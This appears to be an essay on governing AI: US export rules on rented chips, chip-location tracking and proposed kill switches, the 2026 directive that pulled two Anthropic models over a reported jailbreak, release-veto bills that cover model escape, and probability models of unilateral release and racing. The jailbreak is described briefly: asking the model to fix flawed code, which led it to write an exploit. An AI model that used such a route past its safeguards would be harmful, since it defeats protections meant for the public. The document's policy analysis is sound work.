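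BIS's November 2026 rule covers rented chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also applies when the data centre's direct customer is acceptable but trains or provides models for a restricted company (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

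The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. That is about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. Large training runs often achieve around 40% of a chip's top speed. At that rate, 750 H100s would take nearly four years to train the 400-billion-parameter model in the table, and just over a year to reach the EU threshold. The rule therefore affects customers far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low. A low limit makes it harder for a developer to assemble a large cluster from many small rentals, but it also puts much ordinary business under official review.

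The rule covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre operator in Johor bought its chips lawfully for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs permission for the change of use. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files the monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Whatever its effect on security, the rule favours firms that already own much of the world's computing power.

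The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 but nobody enforced, would have restricted exports of chips and the weights of some advanced models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule removes the restriction on weights. BIS still controls exports of chips, which a seller can withhold, but has given up its claim to control those weights, which anyone with a copy can pass on.

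### Cloud providers as private officials

BIS does not have the staff to question every customer of every data centre, so it makes companies do this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. WilmerHale adds that such a refusal creates a presumption that the exporter knows of a violation. An exporter facing this presumption will usually find it safer to give up a doubtful customer.

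Although BIS formally takes over from cloud providers the decision about who may rent a large amount of computing power, the compliance departments of private companies make many of these decisions in practice, because they turn customers away before any official hears of them. Banks do similar screening under laws against money laundering. However, a customer rejected by one bank can try others, while a start-up that needs several thousand of the latest chips has far fewer providers to choose from.

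In *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information about neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power. According to the report, Nvidia now wants to know who a neocloud's customers are and how much capacity they need before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. The evidence is second-hand, since Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the terms. If the report is right, a private supplier learns who its customers' customers are and decides which of its customers can grow, with no published standard and no appeal.

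Cloud providers stand between AI developers and the state and can turn customers away, but they poorly meet the conditions for an independent intermediate body. They earn their income from the customers they are supposed to check, and they need Nvidia's goodwill to obtain chips. They can see who pays and how many chips a customer uses, but often not what the customer is computing. Most importantly, they can reject a customer whom BIS would have approved but cannot accept one whom BIS has rejected, which leaves them less room to disagree with the state than the salaried clergy Tocqueville described.

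The burden also falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, supports safeguards against smuggling. But in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), he said that customers who had already passed background checks were facing an entirely new layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". He has a commercial interest because he sells chips, though he could not yet say whether the rule would reduce his sales.

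### Finding out where a chip is

A licence does little to control where chips go if the buyer can ship them elsewhere. Inspectors can check a chip's location by visiting the site, or by sending the chip a signal from a server whose position is known and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, and probably less than 1,000 over ordinary fibre. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer, provided that the reply really comes from that chip.

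Accounts differ on whether such checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed a bill that would require them and called them "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

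On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring tool, which already covered more than 100,000 chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a read-only program on each server sends data about the chips to a service that Nvidia runs. On the two latest generations of chips, cryptography confirms that the parts are genuine. Customers can then show BIS inspectors which chips they have and where. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are.

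Location checks don't take any decisions away from a data centre that keeps its chips where it promised. They let Nvidia and, on inspection, the US government see where the equipment is. As TecnoAndroid observes, they don't reveal who is using it, because a company can rent chips abroad without importing any parts. Location checks and customer checks therefore depend on each other.

If chips stopped working whenever the US government withdrew its approval, it could close a foreign data centre without asking anyone there. The version of the Chip Security Act that Huizenga (2026) proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* stays well short of this. It would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, but it provides that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside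 a permitted area. This clause does not clearly ban such devices, because it also leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged.

### Where compute rules lose their grip

The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude guide to what it can do, and any fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. Suppose that better methods and data halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and a year later it will fall below the EU threshold of 10^25. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, many unremarkable models will exceed that threshold. Whoever has the right to change the threshold therefore decides, in effect, who is regulated. If officials lower it to keep covering the capabilities that worry them, they also bring in smaller companies and eventually university laboratories.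 Raising it would spare these groups but exclude some of the models the rule was meant to cover.

Thresholds based on training compute can also miss gains in a system's abilities. California's law counts later fine-tuning and training by trial and error towards its threshold, but not the computing power a finished model uses to answer questions. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, have it make a hundred attempts at each hard problem, and select the best one. The system might then solve problems that the same model fails on a single attempt, though the training total is unchanged. A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, giving it some of the larger model's abilities using much less computing power.

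The November export rule is less exposed to this problem because it limits access to chips whatever the customer does with them, with an exemption for systems that only rank or suggest products and content. But more efficient methods weaken this rule too. If a Chinese developer learns to do twice as much with 750 chips, the limit has in effect doubled without any decision by BIS.

Training spread over many sites weakens the assumption that a large run needs a large, visible building. Chips in an ordinary run exchange corrections at every step, so engineers put them close together and connect them with fast links. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results, so an ordinary internet connection is enough. In an early attempt in 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train a 10-billion-parameter model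 on a trillion tokens across several countries. By the rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is far from the frontier and one six-hundredth of the compute used to train the model in the middle row of the table.

Distributing a training run across several sites does not necessarily distribute power. Volunteers could use this method to build a model that none of them could afford alone and make decisions about it together, which would increase the number of people who decide. A large developer could also use it to spread one run over six of its own sites, but the same chief executive would still be in charge of all of them.

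BIS's rule partly addresses computing power that is split across sites. It adds together "linked data centers", defined as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether their sites count as one, and whether to separate the chips that serve restricted customers from the rest. The definition fits an operator that connects its own sites better than it fits a customer that rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies and combines them with its own software. A regulator might still treat that as one arrangement, but each provider would see only a tenth of it.

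Thresholds based on computing power are a reasonable way to decide which developers should answer further questions. A developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test, and most small organisations can see at once that the duties do not apply to them. But a threshold is a poor substitute for the answers, because two models on the same side of it can differ greatly in what they can do.

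### American chip rules at the end of 2026

The November rule took effect on the 19th, but much about it remains unsettled. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have until 17 February to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future supplies.

BIS may not have had the legal power to issue all of the rule. It had earlier advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to such services, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale therefore questions whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule. Nvidia says it will comply but has asked Congress to authorise the rule in law.

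BIS also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. It argues that chips exported to a third country were already "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company was their main remote user. Companies that relied on the earlier guidance now have to consider whether to report themselves. A regulator that can declare that an existing rule already banned a practice has great power over the companies it supervises, whether or not a court eventually agrees.

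Authority has also shifted within the government. BIS (2026) announced that its rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual phrase as a sign that departments disagreed over whether to issue the rule. The apparent disagreement followed a difficult month for the Commerce Department. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that the department's agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling chips. The case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce placed Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November.

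In the same weeks, President Trump, whose government licenses Nvidia's exports, had a say in who runs the company. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive amid questions about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to bring Huang back, and the board reinstated him after 11 days.

Congress is now close to taking some of these decisions itself. In early December the leaders of both houses and the relevant committees agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. None was law at that point, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

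The AI Overwatch Act would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. An earlier draft, which Lau and colleagues described days before, would have made the ban on the most advanced chips permanent. The Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would have American officials negotiate with allies first and then apply US controls to foreign companies such as ASML. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, whether by inspection, company attestation or signal. The original bill, which the U.S. Congress published in 2025, required location checks within 180 days. The June 2026 version allows a year and lets the Commerce Department waive the requirement if it would burden American competitiveness too much.

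The ban would replace officials' judgement on Blackwell-class chips with a rule that Congress debated in public and that neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department could waive for a favoured buyer. Until now, officials have had wide discretion. For the older H200 chip, they approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, one case at a time. Nvidia later stopped the sales despite these approvals. A data centre in Malaysia or Brazil would gain little, since its owner would still need a US licence.

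## How governments gain power over the release of AI systems

Chip rules affect a developer before it trains a model. Governments can also step in later, when a finished model is about to go on sale or already has customers. They often gain this power in four steps. First, something goes wrong, or someone credible warns that it will. Second, officials respond with an emergency or trade power they already have, because a new law would take too long. Third, companies start seeking approval before they act, to avoid another surprise. Fourth, the government creates a permanent office to do what officials had been improvising.

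American drug regulation followed part of this path. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. No law required companies to show that a drug was safe, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. A year later Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But the FDA already existed, and it gained this power through a public vote in Congress, not from companies' habit of asking permission.

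### Veto, licence and ownership

The 1938 drug law gave the FDA a veto. A company that had applied could normally start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress replaced the veto with a licensing system, under which companies had to wait for the agency's approval.

The difference matters most when officials do nothing, perhaps because they are short of staff or afraid of blame.

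| Government's power | If officials do nothing | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over release | The model goes on sale | What to build and when to launch it, unless officials object |
| Licence to release | The model waits | What to build and when to apply |
| Licence to develop | Training does not start | What to propose |
| Ownership | Nothing starts unless the government's managers start it | Whatever the government leaves to it |

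A veto leaves companies the most initiative, but it can still harm them greatly if officials use it on a product people already rely on. The main American case so far was formally a licence requirement but had the effect of a recall.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

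Someone at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

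Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two existing provisions that Lutnick relied on. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under the same regime lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

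The department can impose such a requirement through an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once. According to Lawfare, this avoids the delay of publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters also do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications require (S&P Global, 2026).

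The Commerce Department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, Just Security notes. In August 2022, for example, it wrote to Nvidia and AMD about their most powerful chips, and that October it turned the restriction into a general rule. But Mayer Brown considers it new to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item, or to count access over the internet as an export. Doing so also went against the department's long-standing published advice, and lawyers later found the same weakness in the November rule on rented chips.

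The order's scope is even harder to defend than its novelty. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the military-intelligence provision concerns users from a defined set of countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, but the restrictions lasted only 18 days, which left the court little time to rule.

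### Two accounts of the same Friday

The administration says it first asked for less than the order required. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters.

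Anthropic answered that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the jailbreak was minor. The jailbreak consisted mainly of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws when given the same tasks. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own small Haiku 4.5. The company argued that if a government recalled models for faults like this, it would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

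The public evidence on how serious the flaw was favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked what an ordinary defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose to show Moussouris the report, and officials may have known things they did not publish. Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but the sources could not say what the suspicion was based on. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

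In its complaint about the procedure, Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in statute, with published reasons. Officials who believe that a hacking tool has just become public can't wait months for such a process. That urgency would be a better reason for a short emergency order than for an open-ended one that covers the citizens of allies.

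Other disputes also make the motive hard to judge. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, while Fable remained unavailable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the rest, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of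 serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. Lutnick said he lifted the ban because the company had agreed to find and address security risks, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

### Approval that no law requires

The order ended, but companies now knew what the government could do. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer take part in a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they stay out, which means the scheme is formally voluntary but backed by a threat.

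OpenAI, which had already limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the White House's request, said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN).

Informal approval also gives a company no protection. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable before its release and had approved it. If that is right, officials withdrew their approval within three days, and Anthropic had neither a licence nor an agreed way to appeal. A formal licensing law would have left the company less freedom to decide for itself but might have given it firmer rights. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply equally to all.

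These events fit the four steps only loosely. President Trump signed the executive order that set up the voluntary scheme on 2 June, ten days before the directive, so the incident tightened an existing arrangement. The first warning came from Anthropic rather than from officials. The company had announced that an earlier Mythos model was too good at hacking for wide release, which gave the government a reason to take an interest. The 2022 restrictions on Nvidia's chips followed no single incident.

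### An office without stated powers

The United States has not yet clearly created a permanent office. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The administration now officially calls AI "super intelligence". The group's other leading members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and the administration does not present it as a regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

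The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* observed that Trump did not say what powers the force would have. Its main task is to report within 120 days, or by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, on the risks of AI and the government's proper role. The group will also look at how companies report breaches and how the government could respond under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton has compared the task to finance, where banks developed their risk models with regulators.

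In early December the force was a coordinating group with an unfinished report. It could still matter a great deal, because it answers only to the president and can advise him to block a model, which the commerce secretary has already shown how to do. The decision would then be made centrally, and no agency would have to publish the reasons for it. The government's technical knowledge is outside the group, in the Commerce Department's small testing centre.

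### Europe's powers came from legislation

The European Commission gained stronger formal powers without an emergency. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act allow the European Commission to demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and seek access to the model's source code. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw the model. The Act calls this a "request", but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court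 of Justice.

The European Commission's power is a veto that operates mostly after release. Developers don't need its permission to launch a general-purpose model, so a slow or understaffed Commission doesn't delay launches. The four steps describe this history poorly. ChatGPT's success pushed legislators to add rules for general-purpose models, but they added them to a bill they were already debating, and the Commission could not impose fines until two years after the AI Act became law.

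A veto does not help people who lose a model they want to keep. According to the British MP Al Carns, this happened to British hospitals, companies and researchers in June. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, drew the lesson that infrastructure can be shut off by others if they control it.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed writing the American government's power over AI releases into law. None of the following proposals had become law by early December, and any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

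Senators from both parties spent September negotiating a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could introduce a bill before the election. In November Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that the parties were discussing next year and that he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

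Anthropic has proposed a much narrower veto in a draft bill that members of Congress had privately in early November. As described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if officials could foresee a disaster in the near future, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. If that had been the department's only route in June, it would have had to prove in court that the jailbreak was that dangerous, and on the public evidence it would probably have lost. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from political grudges, but a threshold this high could also stop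 officials from acting until they are nearly certain of a disaster.

The AI Kill Switch Act is one of several proposals about shutting models down. Such measures are attracting support from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The effect of any such law depends on who can order a shutdown. If the law only requires developers to build a shutdown mechanism, they keep the decision and can carry it out more easily. But if an official can order them to use it, the government gains a veto over models that customers already depend on.

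The most centralising bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently prohibit systems far beyond human ability and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need the department's approval both to develop certain advanced models and to release them. The department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected, modified or disabled, and some offenders could face 20 years in prison. The bill was still in committee in early November.

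The November elections gave Democrats both houses, but not enough seats to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a president's veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. They would need four Republican senators to pass most bills, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours slowing AI development, thinks that 60 votes are probably within reach but that an override would be very hard. He sees more hope in attaching measures, such as proper funding for the government's testing centre, to spending bills that a president can hardly refuse.

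Trump's administration has been involved in release decisions even though he has resisted binding rules. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". An official who can write a letter with immediate effect has little reason to want a statute that limits when he can do so.

### The argument over public ownership

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, thinks vetoes and licences leave AI companies with far too much control. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls for the government to take over the companies without paying their owners. He argues that people who say their own product might kill everyone cannot also claim a private right to build it. If they are exaggerating to raise their share prices, he says, they are untrustworthy for a different reason, and the public cannot tell which is true. He scorns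 Anthropic's draft bill, which he reads as permitting a model to kill up to 50 people. He sees control of such a technology as a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

The Defense Production Act would give a president only limited power over the release of AI systems. It lets a president put government orders ahead of others and direct scarce materials, but Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in the 1950s. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. When the United States took over its railways during the First World War, it guaranteed the owners an income, and it returned the lines in 1920.

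Ackerman objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state. The harder problem for him is that confiscation would put their models directly under the control of whoever runs that state. The public would own the models in the way it owns nuclear weapons, and citizens have never had much say over how those are used.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any government ownership of AI companies. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, from "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have held early talks with developers about shares or profits. Thierer argues that people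 discover which ideas work through competition, and that a government with money in one firm would have to choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

His argument is strong against a government owning shares in the companies it regulates, because the government would then lose money whenever it stopped a release. The argument is weaker as a defence of the present market, because discovery through competition works best with many competitors, and the cost of training leaves only a handful of companies at the frontier. His argument also doesn't rule out a narrow government veto under a general law.

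Sacks has a different complaint, that Anthropic stirs up fear of AI to get regulation that suits it. Large developers can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small rival, so this suspicion is worth considering whenever a company drafts its own rules. But Sacks also defended the June directive, under which officials with no stake in Anthropic took its newest product off the market in an afternoon. Thierer had published his warning four days earlier, and the officials' action fits neither his hard nor his soft category.

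## When one decision-maker does better than many

Thierer's argument for competition works best when a failed experiment mainly hurts the people who ran it. But some AI mistakes could hurt everyone, and each additional developer adds another chance of making one. The strongest case for centralisation starts from this risk. A simple probability formula makes the case precise and also shows what can go wrong when many bodies hold a veto.

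### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which any member can alone take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want what is best for everybody. They disagree only because each must estimate whether the action would do more good than harm, and estimates contain errors. The unilateralist's curse is that the action goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile, even if all the others think it a mistake.

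Suppose that n developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and that each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. One developer gets the answer right with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, all n get it right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them releases the model is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 5% with one developer, 14% with three and 40% with ten. The risk rises with the number of developers even though each is as careful as the single one.

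In the model, each member's estimate equals the action's true value plus a random error, so the chance p that a member mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one depends on how harmful it is. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), p is 16%, and the chance that at least one of four members acts is about half. If the harm is three times as large, the chance that anyone misjudges it is only about 1%, even with ten members. The unilateralist's curse is therefore worst in borderline cases, or where members' estimates are very unreliable.

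Australia's rabbits are a real example. Many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. The case of the hydrogen bomb is harder to judge. Perhaps four governments knew how it worked by the late 1970s, and all of them kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the magazine's staff were wrong.

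The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently. If ten developers all rely on the same faulty safety test, they will pass or fail a dangerous model together, and the chance of a release is 5%, the same as for a single developer. Real developers share research, staff and testing methods, so the true figure for ten is probably between 5% and 40%. But the members of the imaginary group have no selfish motives, and a company that earns money from a release is likely to have a higher p.

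A group can avoid the curse without putting one person in charge. Members could pool their evidence, although sharing a dangerous discovery may itself cause the harm. They could also set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model, a member who knows that three others could also act should go ahead only if the benefit looks larger than one standard deviation, rather than larger than zero. Or they could agree on a rule for who decides. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member choose, removes the group's bias towards action. A majority vote does better still, because one person's large error cannot decide the outcome.

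American biologists did something similar in 1974. Without merging their laboratories, they agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. They settled on common guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

A vote also requires deciding who can take part. If only developers able to train a dangerous model can vote, the result is tilted towards release, because the vote excludes everyone who chose not to acquire that ability because they thought the model was a bad idea. The people a release would affect also have a claim to vote, and there may be millions of them.

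The main objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises the original paper's admission that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful corrective. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects agents however they reason. This objection is fair, and the original paper's calculation of how cautious a member should be supports it, but such careful reasoning is a lot to ask of a company with customers waiting.

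### The same formula for vetoes

Now suppose that a project is good and that any one of m bodies can block it. If each wrongly blocks it with probability q, and their errors are independent, the project fails with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m

If five bodies can each veto a project, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, a good project has a 41% chance of being stopped. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions. In the council's early years, the Soviet Union often used this power to keep new countries out of the UN.

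The table compares the two errors. It assumes five independent bodies, each with a 10% chance of misjudging a model in either direction.

| Rule for releasing a model | Dangerous model gets out | Safe model stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| One body decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

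The majority's excellent score depends on the bodies making their errors independently. If all five use the same flawed test, every figure in the table becomes 10%, and four of the bodies add nothing. Real bodies also rarely err equally in both directions. An official who will be blamed for a disaster, but not for a delay, will make far more errors by blocking safe models than by approving dangerous ones.

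Adding approvers can increase the risk of either a dangerous release or a wrongful block. If a developer needs every approval, another approver makes a dangerous release less likely and a wrongful block more likely. If the developer can take a rejected model from one approver to the next until one says yes, another approver has the opposite effect. A law that requires "approval by an independent body" without further detail could mean either arrangement.

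A wrongful block is usually easier to correct than a wrongful release, because the developer can repair the model or apply again, whereas nobody can recall published weights. But blocks can also harm people, though the victims are hard to identify. If a model could have found the flaws in hospitals' software before criminals did, a six-month delay may do serious harm that the official who imposed it never learns about.

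### Why racing teams cut corners

The unilateralist's curse can arise without rivalry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a case with rivalry, in which n teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is c − s, so more safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

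Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

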